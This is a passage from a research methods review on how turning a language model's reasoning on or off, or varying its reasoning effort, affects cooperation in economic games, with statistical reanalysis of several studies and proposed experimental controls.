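In some other hybrids, the switch alters more of the prompt. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) documents the templates of many recent models. The template for GLM-4.6V-Flash adds /nothink to the user's message when thinking is off. When thinking is on, the templates for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B put the experimenter's system prompt in the same turn as the model's reasoning setting. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has no chat template and comes with separate code that formats the prompt for a "chat" or a "thinking" mode. These differences are small, but experimenters need to compare the formatted text in both modes to know whether the toggle holds the rest of the prompt constant.

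### Sampling settings and token limits

Even with the same weights, the two modes can run with different sampling settings. Li and Shirado allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet 8,192 tokens per response, of which it could use up to 6,144 for thinking. They otherwise used the providers' defaults, which can differ between modes, and they do not list the values. Affonso fixed the temperature for all models but gave the thinking ones a higher token limit.

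A higher output limit for the thinking mode is reasonable because the reasoning trace uses up tokens. Giving both modes the same low limit can do more harm. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe and want, in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, and capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever they could. On their hardest benchmark, DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English text, so some of these errors may come from traces that reached the limit before the model could answer. In a cooperation game, the same limit would produce missing or arbitrary choices only with thinking on.

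### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B in single decisions

Li and Shirado ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B through the same games as their three pairs of separate models, with 100 trials per mode. The table gives the effect of turning thinking on, with a 95% interval calculated from their results.

| Model and game | Thinking off | Thinking on | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
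| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 96% | −4 (−9.8 to +0.4) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, public goods game | 99% | 93% | −6 (−12.8 to −0.3) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dictator game | 41.0 | 32.1 | −8.9 (−11.1 to −6.7) |
| Qwen3-30B, prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 0% | −100 (−100 to −94.8) |
| Qwen3-30B, public goods game | 64% | 0% | −64 (−72.7 to −53.6) |
| Qwen3-30B, dictator game | 50.0 | 9.9 | −40.1 (−43.9 to −36.3) |

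The usual approximation for a difference between two rates gives similar intervals. For Claude in the public goods game, the standard error is

√(0.99 × 0.01 / 100 + 0.93 × 0.07 / 100) ≈ 0.027,

and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.4 points around −6. For Qwen3-30B, the standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 100) = 0.048, which gives −64 plus or minus 9.4 points. The approximation is poor when a rate is close to 0% or 100%, so the table uses Newcombe's method for the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game.

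Claude's two small drops are statistically borderline. Li and Shirado report both as significant at the 5% level, but they use a z-test, which is unreliable when so few trials end in defection. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.12 for the prisoner's dilemma and p = 0.065 for the public goods game. The dictator game gives much clearer evidence that thinking made Claude less generous, because its average gift fell by almost 9 points, with a margin of error of about 2.

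The dictator game also avoids the possible bias towards Option A, because it has no such option, and gifts still fell in both models with thinking on. In the 400 trials that offered two options, Claude chose Option A 388 times with thinking off and Qwen3-30B chose it 360 times, so the option's position may have raised both baselines.

With thinking on, Claude still contributed in 93 of 100 public goods games, nearly as often as GPT-4o, which does not reason first and contributed in 96. A model can therefore write a reasoning trace and remain highly cooperative. Turning thinking on changed Qwen3-30B from always cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma to never cooperating. If both modes used the same weights, a difference in training could not explain the change, which would make this the strongest evidence in Li and Shirado's study that a reasoning trace can itself cause defection.

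#### Whether Qwen3-30B was one checkpoint

Li and Shirado probably used a single checkpoint for both of their conditions, but they do not give the exact model name that would confirm it. They describe the conditions as Qwen3-30B "without and with extended thinking", accessed through Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba has offered Qwen3 models of this size both as a hybrid and as separate Instruct and Thinking models. Li and Shirado cite the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, which covers the hybrid, and *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* confirms that the hybrid, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has both modes in one model.

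If the experiments used the separate Qwen3-30B models, those models differ in both training and reasoning trace, as GPT-4o and o1 do. The hybrid model's weights are public, so anyone can check the result by running the two choice games in both modes, which takes 400 short trials.

#### Why there is no single effect of reasoning

In the public goods game, the effects of −6 and −64 differ by 58 points, with a margin of about 11. Their simple average is −35, while a standard pooled estimate, which gives more weight to the more precise result, is −20. The two averages differ only because they weight the results differently, and neither matches the effect in Claude or Qwen3-30B. With only two models, we cannot say what effect to expect in a third.

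Part of the difference may come from the percentage scale. Claude started at 99%, and a model with a strong tendency to cooperate can lose a noticeable amount of that tendency and still cooperate nearly every time. Qwen3-30B started at 64%, where the same shift would change many more choices. It also ended at zero, so its 64-point drop was the largest possible in this game. The larger drop in the prisoner's dilemma therefore does not mean that reasoning had more influence there.

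The dictator game has neither problem, since both models gave an average of between 40 and 50 points without thinking, and neither average fell to zero with it. Thinking reduced Qwen3-30B's average gift by 31 points more than Claude's. With thinking on, Qwen3-30B's gifts had a mean of 9.9 and a standard deviation of 19.2, about what we would see if it still split the points equally in a fifth of trials and gave nothing in the rest. Different reasoning traces may therefore have led to very different gifts, even within one model and one game.

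The effect of thinking varied in the punishment games too. With thinking on, Qwen3-30B punished less in all three. Claude punished a partner who had not returned its gift in 74 of 100 trials with thinking on, compared with 92 with it off, but it punished an unfair stranger slightly more often and demanded slightly more before accepting an offer. If thinking had simply made Claude keep more points for itself, all three measures should have fallen.

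### Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in repeated games

Affonso found that turning thinking on had almost no effect on cooperation in the two models he tested both ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time with thinking off and 39.3% with it on, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 28.5% to 26.5%. Based on his standard deviations and numbers of trials, the effect was −0.5 percentage points for Haiku (95% interval −5.2 to +4.2) and −2.0 for Gemini (95% interval −5.5 to +1.5).

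In Affonso's mostly ten-round games, these intervals rule out an average drop close to Qwen3-30B's, but not one of 4 points, the size of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in the prisoner's dilemma. Neither model was near 0% or 100%, so a larger change in either direction would have been visible. Affonso also randomised the names and order of the options, which removes any bias towards Option A.

The Gemini 2.5 Flash comparison is less certain than the Haiku one, because Affonso labels some models as non-thinking that reason by default. But thinking improved both models' scores on his tests of strategic depth, such as guessing a number based on what other players will guess. If the two Gemini conditions had been identical, Gemini's improvement would have to be chance. Turning thinking on seems to have improved how well the models reasoned about other players without changing how often they cooperated.

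An average can also hide changes in how a model responds to its opponent. Affonso's data give the cooperation rate after each kind of move:

| Model | Previous move by the opponent | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated | 68.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defected | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperated | 54.0% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Defected | 11.1% | 6.6% |

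With thinking on, Gemini cooperated less whether its opponent had just cooperated or defected, and the drop after a defection was large relative to its starting rate. Its opponents were also slightly more cooperative, with 42% of their previous moves being cooperative instead of 39%. If opponents had cooperated 40% of the time in both conditions, Gemini's rates after each move imply that thinking would have lowered its cooperation after the first round by about 4 points. This is still small, but it suggests that the 2-point difference in the overall averages understates the effect of thinking.

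Affonso's figures for Haiku with thinking on are not entirely consistent. He reports average cooperation of 39.3%, but also says that cooperation stays above 55% through round nine, which would put the ten-round average at about 50% or higher. The two figures may cover different games or opponents, and his public dataset should show which.

Li and Shirado found a collapse in one model, while Affonso found none in two others. This could be because the studies differ in their models, the number of rounds, and what players know about each other. A player that can see its partner has just cooperated has a reason to keep cooperating, whether or not it writes a reasoning trace. Affonso's models may also have been reasoning already when thinking was off.

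### Reasoning in the visible answer

A model with thinking off can still reason in its reply. If a prompt asks for a choice and a justification, for example, the model may compare the payoffs before naming an option. This contaminates the off condition, because the experiment then compares reasoning in a thinking block with reasoning in a reply.

A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Let q be the share of off-condition replies that contain reasoning before the choice, and assume that this reasoning affects cooperation exactly as a trace does. Then

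measured effect = (1 − q) × true effect.

The measured effect will be half the true effect if half of the replies contain such reasoning, and zero if all of them do, however large the true effect is.

This problem may affect Affonso's results. He saved the text of models' visible replies and analysed it as reasoning. He counts 545,691 replies of at least 30 characters across 826,990 decisions, so about two-thirds of decisions came with more than the name of an option. In one reply he prints, the model notes that defection is the dominant strategy and then chooses it. The total covers all 25 models and does not show how often Haiku reasoned in its replies. But if Haiku did so two-thirds of the time with thinking off, its measured effect of −0.5 would correspond to a true effect of −1.5, with an interval from about −16 to +13. Affonso's null result would then be weak evidence about whether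 reasoning lowers cooperation.

Li and Shirado's models could also reason in their replies with thinking off. This cannot have affected Qwen3-30B's results much in the prisoner's dilemma, where it always cooperated with thinking off and never with thinking on. The public goods game is harder to interpret because Qwen3-30B defected in 36 of 100 trials with thinking off. If it worked through the payoffs before answering in those trials, the true effect of reasoning would be closer to −100 percentage points than to −64. Claude's effects might be small because it reasoned in both conditions. The published replies should show whether either model reasoned with thinking off.

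Visible reasoning can change a hybrid model's performance even with thinking off. When Gong and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to reason step by step in non-thinking mode, its accuracy on a theory-of-mind benchmark rose from 0.525 to 0.647. In their main comparison, turning thinking on raised accuracy on the same benchmark from 0.586 to 0.680. They do not explain why the two starting points differ, so the gains are only roughly comparable, but reasoning in the reply helped at least as much as the thinking mode did. Because the benchmark measures accuracy, we cannot infer from these results whether visible reasoning would increase or decrease cooperation.

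#### An answer-first control

With thinking off, the prompt requires the model to begin its reply with the name of the chosen option, so any explanation comes after the choice and cannot have influenced it. The experimenter uses the same prompt and answer format with thinking on, but the model writes its trace before the reply.

Models do not always follow such instructions, so the experimenter has to count replies that begin with something else and report them separately. Limiting the reply, but not the trace, to a few tokens prevents a long explanation.

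With open weights, the experimenter can measure the model's preference more precisely by writing the beginning of the reply, "Option", and reading the probabilities that the model assigns to A and B as the next token. This shows how strongly the model favours cooperation even when it would cooperate in all 100 sampled trials. A fall in the probability of cooperation from 99.9% to 97% would be hard to detect by counting choices but obvious from the token probabilities. With thinking on, the experimenter has to average these probabilities over many traces, since each trace can lead to a different choice.

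The ordinary off condition, in which the reply is unrestricted, is also worth keeping. The difference between unrestricted and answer-first replies estimates the effect of visible reasoning, although the instruction to answer immediately could have its own effect. Running Haiku 4.5 in all three conditions would show whether Affonso's null result reflects contamination.

A baseline without reasoning is also useful in repeated games, because factors other than reasoning can lower cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varies how much of the game's history a model sees and reports results for a "no-reasoning" setting. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99.1% of decisions at a history length of 1 and in 25.3% at a history length of 80, while Gemma-3-12B stayed at 100%. Researchers who turned thinking on and lengthened the history at the same time could mistake the effect of the history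 for an effect of reasoning.

### Negotiation with reasoning on and off

Reasoning can help two models reach a good agreement even if it makes them less willing to give something up for nothing. Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Thought*, had copies of the same model negotiate with each other in English, German and Italian. They used three games:

- In Deal or No Deal, two players divide a set of items that each values differently. In half of the games they try to maximise their own score, and in the other half the sum of both scores.
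- In Clean Up, each player sees only its own grid of objects, and the two have to make their grids identical.
- In Air Balloon Survival, the players agree on which items to keep under a weight limit, without knowing each other's preferences.

The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how often the models complete a game by its rules and how good the outcome is. The table shows the average over all games and languages.

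| Model | What changes between conditions | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Reasoning setting | 61.1 | 92.5 | +31.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | Reasoning setting | 61.4 | 90.5 | +29.1 |
| Claude 4 | Reasoning setting | 62.6 | 86.6 | +24.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | Reasoning setting | 10.8 | 15.2 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3 80B | Separate Instruct and Thinking models | 19.0 | 75.0 | +56.0 |
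| Llama 3.3 70B | Further training on DeepSeek-R1's output | 35.7 | 15.1 | −20.6 |

The largest gain and the only loss both come from comparisons between separate models. Hakimov and colleagues suggest that distillation may explain the loss for Llama. The other four comparisons are closer to turning reasoning on and off in a single model, and all four show gains, from 4 to 31 points. However, for a closed model such as GPT-5, "off" may mean the lowest available effort rather than no reasoning.

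The gains vary by game even within one model. In English, reasoning raised Claude 4's score from 26.2 to 83.8 in Air Balloon Survival but only from 90.1 to 94.4 in Deal or No Deal, where it had little room to improve. Air Balloon Survival requires the model to search many combinations of items and weights. This pattern suggests that reasoning helped mainly with calculation.

These scores do not measure the cooperation rate. In Clean Up and half of the Deal or No Deal games, the players share a goal, so helping the partner requires no sacrifice. In the other Deal or No Deal games, the quality score depends on whether one player could gain without the other losing. A deal that gives every item to one player can receive full marks if that player values all of them. Air Balloon Survival comes closer to measuring fairness because its score is the harmonic mean of the two players' results. Results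 of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.18, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5. However, even a self-interested player has to find a deal the partner will accept.

Whether a model follows the rules also affects its score. Nemotron with reasoning on completed no games of Deal or No Deal in German because it kept writing its proposals in English, so its score of zero is not evidence of how it would have negotiated.

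Air Balloon Survival also has a contaminated off condition, because Claude 4 reasoned in some of the games that count as "off". In some experiments, the prompt asks players to write out their strategic reasoning before each proposal, and the game hides this text from the partner. Hakimov and colleagues varied this instruction deliberately, so separate scores with and without it would show how much the written reasoning contributed.

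Hakimov and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.1 only with reasoning off and treat it as having only one mode. But *RLCascadeRouter* (2026), a study of how to route questions between models, describes DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, an update of that model, as a hybrid that can run with reasoning on or off. Switching reasoning on and off in one of DeepSeek's hybrids allows a cleaner comparison than testing V3 against R1, because those two models also differ in their training.

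*AgentWebBench* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking on and off in tasks where several agents work together to find information on the web. Turning thinking on raised the multi-agent system's web-search score from 12.26% to 33.42%. As in Clean Up, the agents share a goal and have no reason to defect, so the gain shows better coordination, but not whether thinking would make DeepSeek-V3.2 contribute more or less to a public good.

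Toggling thinking could also clarify existing results for newer models. De Melo and colleagues describe Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 as having configurable extended thinking, but they compare these models with an older generation. Running the newer models in the same 20-round prisoner's dilemma with thinking on and off would separate the effect of the reasoning trace from other changes between generations. The models would have to cooperate often enough with thinking off for a drop to be detectable, and Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect in single-shot dilemmas in either mode.

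## Varying how much a model reasons

A thinking toggle lets researchers measure a model's cooperation rate with reasoning off and with it on. If the model also has a reasoning budget, they can measure the rate at more levels and plot it against the amount of reasoning to get a dose-response curve.

Plotting cooperation against reasoning length shows where cooperation changes. If it falls steadily, each extra stretch of reasoning contributes to the fall. If it drops once and then stays level, a short trace may be enough to work out that defection yields a higher payoff. The curve can also reverse, for example if the reasoning first identifies the dominant strategy and only later covers what happens when everyone follows it. Comparing only reasoning on with reasoning off could show the same drop in the first two cases and could miss a reversal.

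Comparing low with high effort also avoids the toggle's problem with the empty thinking block, because the model writes a trace both times.

*Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark of team coordination, shows that the effects of more reasoning can be uneven. Teams running on Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. Of the 216 teams in each condition, 71 never acted with thinking off, 36 with capped thinking and 51 with no cap. Testing only the two extremes would not have revealed that inaction fell and then rose.

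A flat curve is harder to interpret. In *SCARCE* (2026), where coding agents compete for work, GPT-5.6 Luna showed no relational or coalition behaviour at either high or maximum effort. Because neither behaviour appeared, we cannot tell whether effort has no effect on them or whether they were too rare for an effect to show.

### Effort labels and token limits

An effort label such as "low" or "high" leaves the amount of reasoning to the model. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports how many tokens two OpenAI models wrote per move in tic-tac-toe:

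| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 1,055 | 3,527 | 7,248 |
| GPT-5 mini | 351 | 763 | 1,899 |

The effort labels do change how much the models write, but two models with the same label may do very different amounts of reasoning. For example, GPT-5 nano wrote more at low effort than GPT-5 mini did at medium effort.

A token limit sets a maximum, which the model may never reach. *TimeStampEval* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash thinking budgets from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens on a search task, and the model typically used 600 to 850 tokens whatever the budget. Accuracy also barely changed, as we would expect if the amount of reasoning stayed the same. A researcher who ran a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with those budgets might report that more reasoning has no effect on cooperation, even though the model had not reasoned more.

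Limits that are too low cause a different problem because they can cut a response off before the model answers, especially when the trace and the answer share the limit. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) capped the total output of Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems. At 256 tokens, 98.6% of responses with thinking on hit the cap and accuracy was 18.0%, compared with 87.5% with thinking off. The few responses that finished were all correct, so the cap lowered accuracy by cutting responses off, not by making the reasoning worse. In a cooperation game, responses cut off this way would leave choices missing, and the result would depend on how the researcher handles them.

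Forced truncation avoids this by ending the reasoning trace at a chosen point and leaving the model enough tokens to answer. No cooperation study has yet used it in full, though two have varied effort labels.

### A public goods game with punishments and rewards

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted a game that economists had run with human players. Seven copies of the same model play 15 rounds. In every round, each copy joins one of two institutions, then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to that institution's pool. The members of each institution then split 1.6 times its pool equally.

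Each agent also gets 20 tokens every round that members of the sanctioning institution can spend on rewarding or punishing one another after seeing what each member contributed. Each token spent on a reward adds 1 to the recipient's payoff, and each token spent on punishment subtracts 3. Members of the sanction-free institution keep their 20. If all seven agents contribute everything and nobody punishes, each earns 52 tokens a round. If nobody contributes, each earns 40.

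In the study's main comparison, the four traditional models contributed between 13.71 tokens (GPT-4o) and 18.71 tokens (Llama 3.3 70B) on average, while the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini contributed 9.24 and 5.39. The study counts giving 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding, which o1-mini did in 69% of its decisions and the traditional models never did.

These models differ in far more than reasoning, as GPT-4o and o1 do in Li and Shirado's experiment. The traditional models also wrote out some reasoning, because the prompt told every model to fill in a "reasoning" field before stating its choice. The comparison is therefore between models with and without reasoning training.

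Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify these written reasons. Models that established and kept high cooperation gave cooperative arguments for 91.5% of their contribution decisions, compared with 28.1% for o1-mini, whose cooperation collapsed. This shows that the stated reasons match the choices, but not that they produced them, since a model already inclined to contribute would also write a cooperative justification.

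#### o3-mini at three effort levels

The better evidence about reasoning at answer time comes from o3-mini, which the study ran at low, medium and high effort.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Cost per run | $1.99 | $2.41 | $8.39 |
| Mean contribution, out of 20 | 9.28 | 11.07 | 12.57 |
| Share of choices for the sanctioning institution | 42.9% | 100% | 70.5% |
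| Contributions of 15 or more | 0% | 10.7% | 65.7% |
| Contributions of 5 or fewer | 7.2% | 0% | 29.5% |
| Payoff per agent per round | 43.71 | 41.47 | 36.95 |

Contributions from o3-mini rose with reasoning effort. We would expect the opposite if longer traces were the reason o1-mini contributes less than GPT-4o. However, o3-mini always reasons, so we have no measurement of its contributions without reasoning. The first few hundred tokens of reasoning could lower contributions sharply and later ones restore part of them. Even at high effort, o3-mini contributed less than every traditional model.

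The costs suggest that the amount of reasoning rose very unevenly across the three effort levels. Moving from low to medium effort added $0.42 to the cost of a run, and moving from medium to high added $5.98. If the prompts were about equally long at each level, nearly all the additional reasoning came in the second step. Yet contributions rose by 1.79 tokens in the first step and 1.50 in the second.

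#### Why payoffs fell

The rules of the game explain how agents could contribute more and earn less. Each contributed token costs its giver 1 and adds 1.6 to the group's payout, a net gain of 0.6. A reward moves one token from one agent to another and leaves the total unchanged. A punishment token costs the group 4, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. With c for the average contribution and p for the average number of punishment tokens that an agent assigns in a round,

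average payoff = 40 + 0.6c − 4p.

At low effort, contributions of 9.28 would have earned each agent 45.57 tokens without punishment. The agents earned 43.71, so punishment reduced each agent's payoff by 1.86. By the same calculation, the loss was 5.17 at medium effort and 10.59 at high effort. From low to high effort, the extra contributions added about 2 tokens to each agent's payoff and the extra punishment removed almost 9.

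Dividing the losses by 4 gives 0.46, 1.29 and 2.65 punishment tokens per agent per round. Part of this increase comes from where the agents went, because only members of the sanctioning institution can punish. Each member assigned about 1.1 punishment tokens at low effort, 1.3 at medium and 3.8 at high. The loss therefore grew at medium effort mainly because every agent joined the sanctioning institution, and at high effort because its members punished much more. (The medium figures are uncertain, as the study's cumulative payoff for that level implies 42.92 tokens per round instead of 41.47. With that payoff, the loss at medium effort would be 3.72, and each member would have assigned about 0.9 punishment tokens, slightly fewer than at low effort. The loss per agent would still grow at each level.)

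The choice of institution also makes the rise in contributions harder to interpret. An agent that can lose 3 tokens for every punishment has a selfish reason to contribute, and at medium effort all the agents faced that threat. More reasoning may have made o3-mini more willing to help the group, or it may have led agents to choose an institution where giving little can be punished. Randomly assigning agents to institutions at each effort level would separate these explanations.

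#### The split behind the high-effort average

At high effort, o3-mini contributed a mean of 12.57 tokens, but few of its individual contributions were close to that. Seven agents made 105 decisions over 15 rounds, and the percentages correspond to 69 contributions of at least 15 tokens, 31 of at most 5 tokens, and only five in between. At low effort, o3-mini mostly contributed about 10 tokens, half of its endowment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe its behaviour as fixed at low and medium effort and as oscillating between cooperation and defection at high effort.

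The shape of the curve therefore depends on the measure. The average contribution and the share of high contributions both rise with each level of effort, but the share of decisions that are not free-riding rises from 92.8% to 100% at medium effort, then falls to 70.5% at high effort. A researcher who recorded only whether an agent free-rode would conclude that medium effort helps cooperation and high effort harms it.

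#### How precise the three points are

The high-effort point rests on a single run because the researchers' budget did not allow more. The 105 decisions in that run are not independent, because the agents see one another's past contributions and can punish each other. One early defection may therefore set off a series of others. A second run could have settled into steady cooperation or collapsed, and we cannot estimate from one run how likely either is.

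Low and medium effort have five runs each. The study reports their contributions as 9.28 ± 1.23 and 11.07 ± 1.00 without saying what the margins measure. They cannot both be the spread of individual decisions, since 10.7% of medium-effort contributions were 15 tokens or more, which alone implies a standard deviation of at least 1.36. If they are standard deviations between runs, the standard error of the difference is

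√(1.23² / 5 + 1.00² / 5) ≈ 0.71,

and the 95% interval for the rise of 1.79 tokens runs from about 0.1 to 3.4. On that reading, there is modest evidence that contributions rose between low and medium effort. The further rise at high effort could be an accident of one run.

The study's robustness checks did not repeat the comparison of effort levels, and nobody else has. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the multiplier, the punishment rules, the endowment and the wording, but only for Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini, with one run per variation. Llama kept contributing most of its tokens and o1-mini kept contributing far less, so the contrast between those two models is fairly robust.

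### Gemini 3 Flash and a similar co-player

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*) use a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in the other experiment that varies effort. Each player receives 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the cooperator 0. In the prompt, the researchers tell the model to maximise its own points and that the other agent's decision-making is a given percentage similar to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

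The similarity score avoids a floor effect. Without any mention of similarity, Gemini 3 Flash and the other recent models in the study defected almost every time, so reasoning effort could not lower cooperation much further. With the score, most of the models moved from defection to cooperation as similarity increased, so effort could either raise or lower cooperation.

#### Where the 50% threshold comes from

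Suppose the model reads a similarity of s as the probability that the other player makes the same choice as it does, and assumes that the other player otherwise defects. Its expected points are then

cooperate: 2s + 0(1 − s) = 2s

defect: 1s + 1(1 − s) = 1.

Cooperation earns more when 2s > 1, or when similarity is above 50%. For general payoffs, the threshold is (P − S) / (R − S), where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone.

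With these payoffs, the threshold is still 50% if the dissimilar player cooperates with a fixed probability q instead of always defecting. Cooperating then earns an expected 2s + 2q(1 − s) points, and defecting earns s + (1 + 2q)(1 − s). The difference is 2s − 1 for any q, because defecting against the dissimilar player gains exactly 1 point whether that player cooperates or defects.

A few of the models instead assumed that a player who does not make the same choice makes the opposite one. Defecting then earns s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s, so cooperation is better only when similarity exceeds 75%. The calculation also depends on treating one's own choice as evidence about the other player's. A player who rejects that idea will defect at every level of similarity, because defection is still the dominant strategy. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity.

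#### What higher effort changed

Kundu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash at four effort levels. At low effort, the model switched gradually from defecting to cooperating over several similarity scores. At high effort, it switched very sharply, defecting below 50% and cooperating above it, in line with the calculation.

For this model, the sign of the effect depends on the similarity score. Where low effort produced a mixture of choices, more reasoning would lower cooperation at scores below 50% and raise it at scores above 50%. An average over all the scores could therefore be near zero even though effort had changed many decisions. Because the prompt tells the model to maximise its points, the result shows that reasoning makes Gemini better at finding the action that earns the most points. We can infer little from it about how generous Gemini would be without that instruction.

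At the lowest level, which the study labels "no reasoning", the prompt asked only for a decision, while at the other levels it also asked for step-by-step reasoning. A difference between the lowest level and the rest could therefore come from the effort level or the prompt. The comparison between low and high effort does not have this problem because both prompts asked for reasoning.

Each combination of effort and similarity has only ten samples. If Gemini cooperated in all ten, its true cooperation rate could still be as low as 69% at the 95% confidence level, and if it never cooperated, the rate could be as high as 31%. The difference between ten cooperative choices at one similarity score and six at the next would not be statistically significant (p = 0.09 by Fisher's exact test). A switch that looks immediate may therefore be a little more gradual.

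The pattern across all 11 similarity scores is stronger evidence for a sharper switch than any single comparison. Fitting a curve to all the scores at each effort level and comparing the slopes would use the whole pattern and give a margin of error for the difference. Kundu and colleagues report no such test, and they varied effort in only one model.

### Why long traces are not a random dose

Running a model many times at one setting and checking whether it cooperates less when its trace is longer does not estimate the effect of reasoning, though it is easier than varying the setting. The model's trace length depends on the situation and on how the reasoning is going.

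*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) shows that a model's reasoning trace can depend on its opponent. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against five fixed strategies. Against opponents that always cooperate or always defect, the model used about 31% of its trace to identify the opponent's strategy. Against less obvious opponents it used half that share, and by the late rounds about 50% of the trace was backtracking and repeating the history. If ambiguous opponents lead to both longer traces and different choices, trace length will correlate with cooperation even if the extra text has no effect.

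Holding the question constant removes that confounder, but errors can still cause longer reasoning if a model that has started down a wrong path keeps checking and correcting itself. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, compared both approaches on simple counting questions with irrelevant material inserted. When they sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on questions with five distractors fell from 70% for the shortest responses to 30% for the longest. This pattern did not appear when they varied the requested reasoning budget.

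#### Assigned effort as an instrument

Randomly assigning the effort level solves the problem of self-selected reasoning lengths. Comparing cooperation at low and high effort gives the causal effect of the setting, without further assumptions about what happens inside the reasoning trace. To estimate the effect of the reasoning tokens themselves, a researcher can use assigned effort as an instrumental variable. This assumes that the setting affects cooperation only by changing the number of tokens.

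Write Z for the assigned effort, D for the number of reasoning tokens and Y for cooperation, coded as 1 or 0. The estimate is

effect per token = (mean Y at high Z − mean Y at low Z) / (mean D at high Z − mean D at low Z).

The tic-tac-toe results illustrate this, with optimal moves in place of cooperation. From low to high reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini's share of optimal moves rose from 75.8% to 92.2%, and its output rose from 351 to 1,899 tokens per move. This is an increase of 16.4 percentage points over 1,548 additional tokens, or about 1.1 points per 100 tokens.

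The medium level shows that the gain per token fell steeply as effort increased, which this average hides. The gain was 3.1 points per 100 tokens between low and medium effort, and 0.3 between medium and high. A single estimate of the effect per token applies only to the range of token counts that the effort settings produced, so testing three levels is much more informative than testing two.

The method needs several assumptions. One is that the effort setting is randomly assigned, which is easy to arrange because the experimenter chooses it. Another is that the setting changes the number of tokens, which researchers can check by recording token counts. Gema and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the requested budget and the length of the trace. In *TimeStampEval* the budget hardly changed the model's token use, so it would have been useless as an instrument.

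Higher effort should also never shorten the trace in the situations under study. If it lengthened some traces and shortened others, the estimate would mix the effects for the two groups with opposite signs and could be wrong for both.

The hardest assumption to defend is that effort affects cooperation only through the number of tokens. Outsiders don't fully know what an effort label changes in a closed model, and the label may alter how the model reasons as well as how long. Budgets written into the prompt are a more obvious risk. Gema and colleagues used keywords such as "think harder" along with a number of tokens, and they acknowledge that such instructions may be confounders. A model told to "think harder" before a prisoner's dilemma may treat the game as a trick question. Li and Shirado ran the same risk when they asked GPT-4o for a set number of reasoning steps.

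Repeated group games need one more condition because each agent's choices affect the others. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave all seven agents the same effort level, so their results describe what happens when a whole group reasons more. Changing one agent's effort while keeping the other six at a fixed level would measure the effect on a single player.

### Cutting the trace at a fixed length

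With open models, an experimenter can directly control how much a model reasons. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced a technique for this, called budget forcing, in their 2025 work on the s1 model. As *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes it, the experimenter inserts the marker that ends the reasoning once the trace reaches the budget. If the model is about to stop earlier, the experimenter adds "Wait" and lets it continue. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) uses the same idea to make every trace exactly the same length.

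Extending and shortening a trace are different treatments. Cutting a trace removes text that the model would have written. Adding "Wait" makes the model continue after it had finished, and the word may suggest that its conclusion was wrong. A model that had decided to defect could switch to cooperation because of that hint.

The length at which more reasoning stops helping also depends on the problem. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, accuracy on easy mathematics problems peaked at about 1,500 tokens, while hard problems benefited from up to about 8,000. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma has four outcomes and needs little calculation. Most of the effect of reasoning on cooperation may therefore occur within the first few hundred tokens, so an experiment that starts at 1,000 tokens could find that cooperation changes little with length.

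Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a protocol in *S1Arena-MM* that would suit this problem, although their benchmark tests decisions about images, video and audio, not cooperation. For each question, the model writes one reasoning trace of up to 2,048 tokens. To test a smaller budget, they cut that trace at an earlier point, close it as the chat template does, and read the probability the model gives to each answer.

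In a cooperation game, an experimenter could cut each reasoning trace at 0, 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens and plot the probability of cooperating at each length. Every budget then uses the beginning of the same trace. If each budget had a separate trace, a difference between 256 and 1,024 tokens could arise because the longer trace happened to take another line of reasoning.

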